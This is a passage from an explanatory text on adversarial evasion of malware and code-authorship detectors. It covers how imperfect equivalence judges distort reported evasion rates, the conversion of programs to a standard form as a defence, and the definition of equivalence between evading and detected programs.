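The guarantees for the 2005 detector assume that two of its subroutines are perfect. One finds every path that a program can take, and the other decides whether a piece of code leaves a value unchanged. The halting argument shows that no perfect version of the second can exist for arbitrary code. According to the extended version of 2008, if the idealised detector, with perfect subroutines, is incomplete for a disguise, the real one is too, but the real one may be incomplete even if the idealised one is complete. The "no" in the table therefore also applies to the real detector, but the three "yes" entries may not.

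The extended version also proves that ordinary signature matching is generally sound but not complete, and states that for any given detector, some obfuscation can defeat it. A detector that flags everything is an exception. So a useful detector can be complete for a list of obfuscations, but not for all of them.

### What a faulty judge does to a reported rate

Suppose an attack reports success on 80 of 100 detected seeds, with one variant for each. Someone then checks the 80 variants and finds that 25% are not equivalent to their seeds. That leaves 60 valid successes:

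$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.60.$$

The evidence supports an evasion rate of 60%, but the same attack might have had a different rate with a better judge. The search for a seed stopped when the faulty judge accepted a bad variant, and it might have found a valid one if it had continued. To find out, researchers have to rerun the search with the better judge, as Morris and colleagues did with TextFooler.

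Researchers often check only a sample. If they check 20 of the 80 variants and find that 5 are not equivalent, the estimated share that is not equivalent is still 25%. But a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 9% to 49%, so the supported evasion rate could be from about 41% to 73%.

The correction also changes if the attack finds several variants per seed, because one valid variant is enough. Suppose it finds three for each of the 80 seeds, and each variant has a 25% chance of being invalid, independently of the others. On average, all three are invalid for only one seed in 64, so the expected rate is almost 79%. Xu and colleagues' PDF attack found an average of 34 undetected variants per seed against PDFrate. A few random sandbox errors would hardly affect its evasion rate, but an error affecting every variant of a seed could.

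A judge that is too strict has the opposite effect. Suppose that for half of the 20 seeds on which the attack failed, it had found a valid undetected variant but the judge had rejected it. Adding these 10 seeds to the 60 valid successes gives a rate of 70%. In general, if $R$ is the reported rate, $q$ the share of successful seeds without a valid variant, and $s$ the share of failed seeds with a valid undetected variant that the judge rejected, the corrected rate is

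$$R(1 - q) + (1 - R)s.$$

Researchers can estimate $q$ by checking the published successes, but to estimate $s$ they would also have to keep and check the rejected variants.

Even with a perfect judge, the rate remains a lower bound, because the attack tries only a limited set of changes.

Mistakes about which inputs are equivalent can also weaken a defence. In one experiment, Eykholt and colleagues trained a classifier on altered feature vectors from an attack designed for images. This raised its accuracy on valid altered inputs only from 19% to 29%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs from 92% to 82%. They point out that the altered vectors may not correspond to any real input. However, similar training worked much better in the PDF experiments.

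### Converting programs to a standard form

A defender can avoid some of these comparisons by converting every program to a standard form, as Wang and colleagues do before identifying who wrote a piece of source code.

Finding an exact standard form could require listing every equivalent version of a program, which can grow exponentially in number as more changes are permitted. Wang and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. They count the features that have an interchangeable alternative, such as one of two styles of loop or print command, and apply only changes that reduce the total. Each change lowers the total by at least one, so a program with a total of 12 reaches its final form in at most 12 steps.

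The test used 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight contest problems. The attacker could make 42 kinds of change, and the conversion covered 35 of them. The table shows how often a neural network identified the right author.

| Files | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Conversion to a standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Altered with any of the 42 changes | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
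| Altered with only the 7 changes that the conversion ignores | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

The conversion greatly improved accuracy under attack, but 71.5% is too high an estimate. An attacker with all 42 changes available could use only the seven that the conversion doesn't undo, and that attack reduced accuracy to 49.9%. The broader search was less effective, probably because the conversion undid many of the changes it tried. It also started from the original file, while the narrower search started from the standard form.

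The shortcut is also imperfect on the 35 changes it covers. An attack that used only those changes reduced accuracy to 73.7%, whereas an exact standard form would have kept it at 78.7%.

Adversarial training did badly partly because it used a weaker attack to save time. The network reached about 60% accuracy against that attack but only 25.1% against the full search.

Wang and colleagues consider the loss on unaltered files worthwhile if a sizable portion of the inputs come from attackers. One can work out how large it has to be. Let $a$ be the share of files that an attacker has altered. Conversion loses 9.7 percentage points on the unaltered files and, at best, gains 70.6 on the altered ones. The two balance when

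$$9.7(1 - a) = 70.6a, \qquad \text{so } a \approx 12\%.$$

If the attacker uses the seven changes that the conversion ignores, the gain is 49.0 points and the break-even share rises to about 17%. These numbers are for identifying authors, not detecting malware. A company that scans mostly harmless files would see far fewer altered ones, but it might accept more errors overall to avoid missing a dangerous file.

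### Why ignoring style costs accuracy

Part of the loss occurs because changes that don't affect behaviour can remove useful information. For example, Wang and colleagues left variable names as they were because standardising them could obscure who wrote the code, so an attacker can still imitate another programmer's names.

They describe the same problem with zip tools that have the same static features as ransomware. Suppose zip tool developers agree to put a secret pattern in their files that doesn't change what the programs do. Adding the pattern to any program gives an equivalent program, but files with the pattern are now mostly harmless and files without it are mostly ransomware, so two equivalent inputs can have different most likely labels.

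The following invented numbers show what happens if the detector ignores the pattern. The 1,000 files look the same in every other respect.

| | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Zip tools | 540 | 60 |
| Ransomware | 20 | 380 |

A detector that flags every file without the pattern is right about 540 zip tools and 380 ransomware files, an accuracy of 92%. If it first removes the pattern from every file, it has to give all 1,000 files the same answer. The most accurate answer is "benign", which is right for the 600 zip tools (60%) but misses all the ransomware, so the detector would need other features to be useful.

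Wang and colleagues reply that the advantage will not last, because malware authors will eventually discover the pattern and copy it, and zip tool developers may gradually stop using it. If all 400 ransomware files carried the pattern, the detector that relies on it would catch none of them and still flag 60 zip tools. Its accuracy would fall to 54%, below that of the detector that ignores the pattern.

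The reply is persuasive if copying is easy and attackers know what to copy, as with fonts and metadata in PDFs. But in this example, the detector that uses the pattern remains more accurate until 85% of the ransomware has it. A defender who can retrain in time might reasonably use the pattern while it works, although evading inputs would exist throughout.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if every permitted change can be undone, the best detector that works on standard forms is as accurate under attack as the best detector of any kind. To see why, suppose a malware detector misses one file in a group of interchangeable versions. Attackers who know this will all use that version, so alerts on the other versions will flag only harmless files. The detector would do at least as well if it labelled the whole group benign.

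The result can fail when changes work in only one direction. In one example, a rare file (2% of inputs) can be turned into either of two common files (49% each) that have different correct labels, but neither common file can be turned back into the rare one. A conversion that treats all three as equivalent has to give them the same label, so it is right only about half the time. A detector that labels the two common files separately is right for 98% of inputs, even under attack.

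Wang and colleagues treat changes that preserve a program's behaviour as reversible by default. But an attacker's changes may not be reversible, as with the imports added to Windows programs.

### The same behaviour or the same result

An attacker may not care whether a missed program behaves like a detected one, as long as it gets her what she wants. Suppose she wants a company's customer list. Program A uploads the list all at once, and the detector catches it. Program B, which someone else wrote from scratch, sends the list in small pieces over a week, and the detector misses every version of B. Whether B is an evading input depends on what equivalence requires.

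| Missed program | If equivalent programs must behave the same | If they need only achieve the same result |
|---|---|---|
| A rewritten version of A that does the same things | evading | evading |
| B, which takes the same list in a different way | uniform miss | evading |
| A program that encrypts the list for ransom, also missed in every version | uniform miss | uniform miss |

In a variation on their framework, Dalla Preda and colleagues let the analyst choose which states of a piece of malware are "interesting", such as its network operations, and ignore the rest. Two versions that perform independent steps in a different order then match if their interesting states are the same. A and B differ if the analyst counts each network operation, but they match if the only interesting state is the one in which the attacker has the whole list.

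*Cure of Computer Viruses* makes a similar distinction. Two versions of a virus may have the same viral effect but different side effects. They are equivalent for someone who cares only about the virus's spread, but not for someone who cares about everything it does.

Karbab's definition of a valid variant leaves room for side effects too. In simplified form, if $T(P)$ is the variant of a program $P$, it requires that

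$$\text{every behaviour of } P \text{ has an equivalent among the behaviours of } T(P).$$

Karbab calls the condition equivalence, but it only requires a variant to do everything the original did. A variant that steals the customer list and also sends spam would satisfy it, but the original would not count as a variant of that new program, because it sends no spam. A one-way condition is enough for most attackers, but the definition of an evading input needs a relation that holds in both directions. Requiring each program to do everything the other does would provide one, and would exclude the variant that sends spam.

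A relation based on results has to specify the result fairly narrowly. If the result is "makes money", then once the detector catches one profitable program, every profitable program it misses counts as an evading input. Dang and colleagues' definition has the same problem. "Obtains this company's customer list" is specific enough to separate the programs in the table.

An input can also be evading without helping the attacker. For example, a phishing page may look and work exactly like a detected page but reach only people who have no account with the bank it imitates. The miss still counts because the page is harmful in the sense that it would steal the password of a customer who believed it.

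A broad relation makes it easier for the defender to find a detected equivalent, but makes that equivalent less informative. Program B shares almost nothing with A except its result, so comparing the two reveals little about what to repair.
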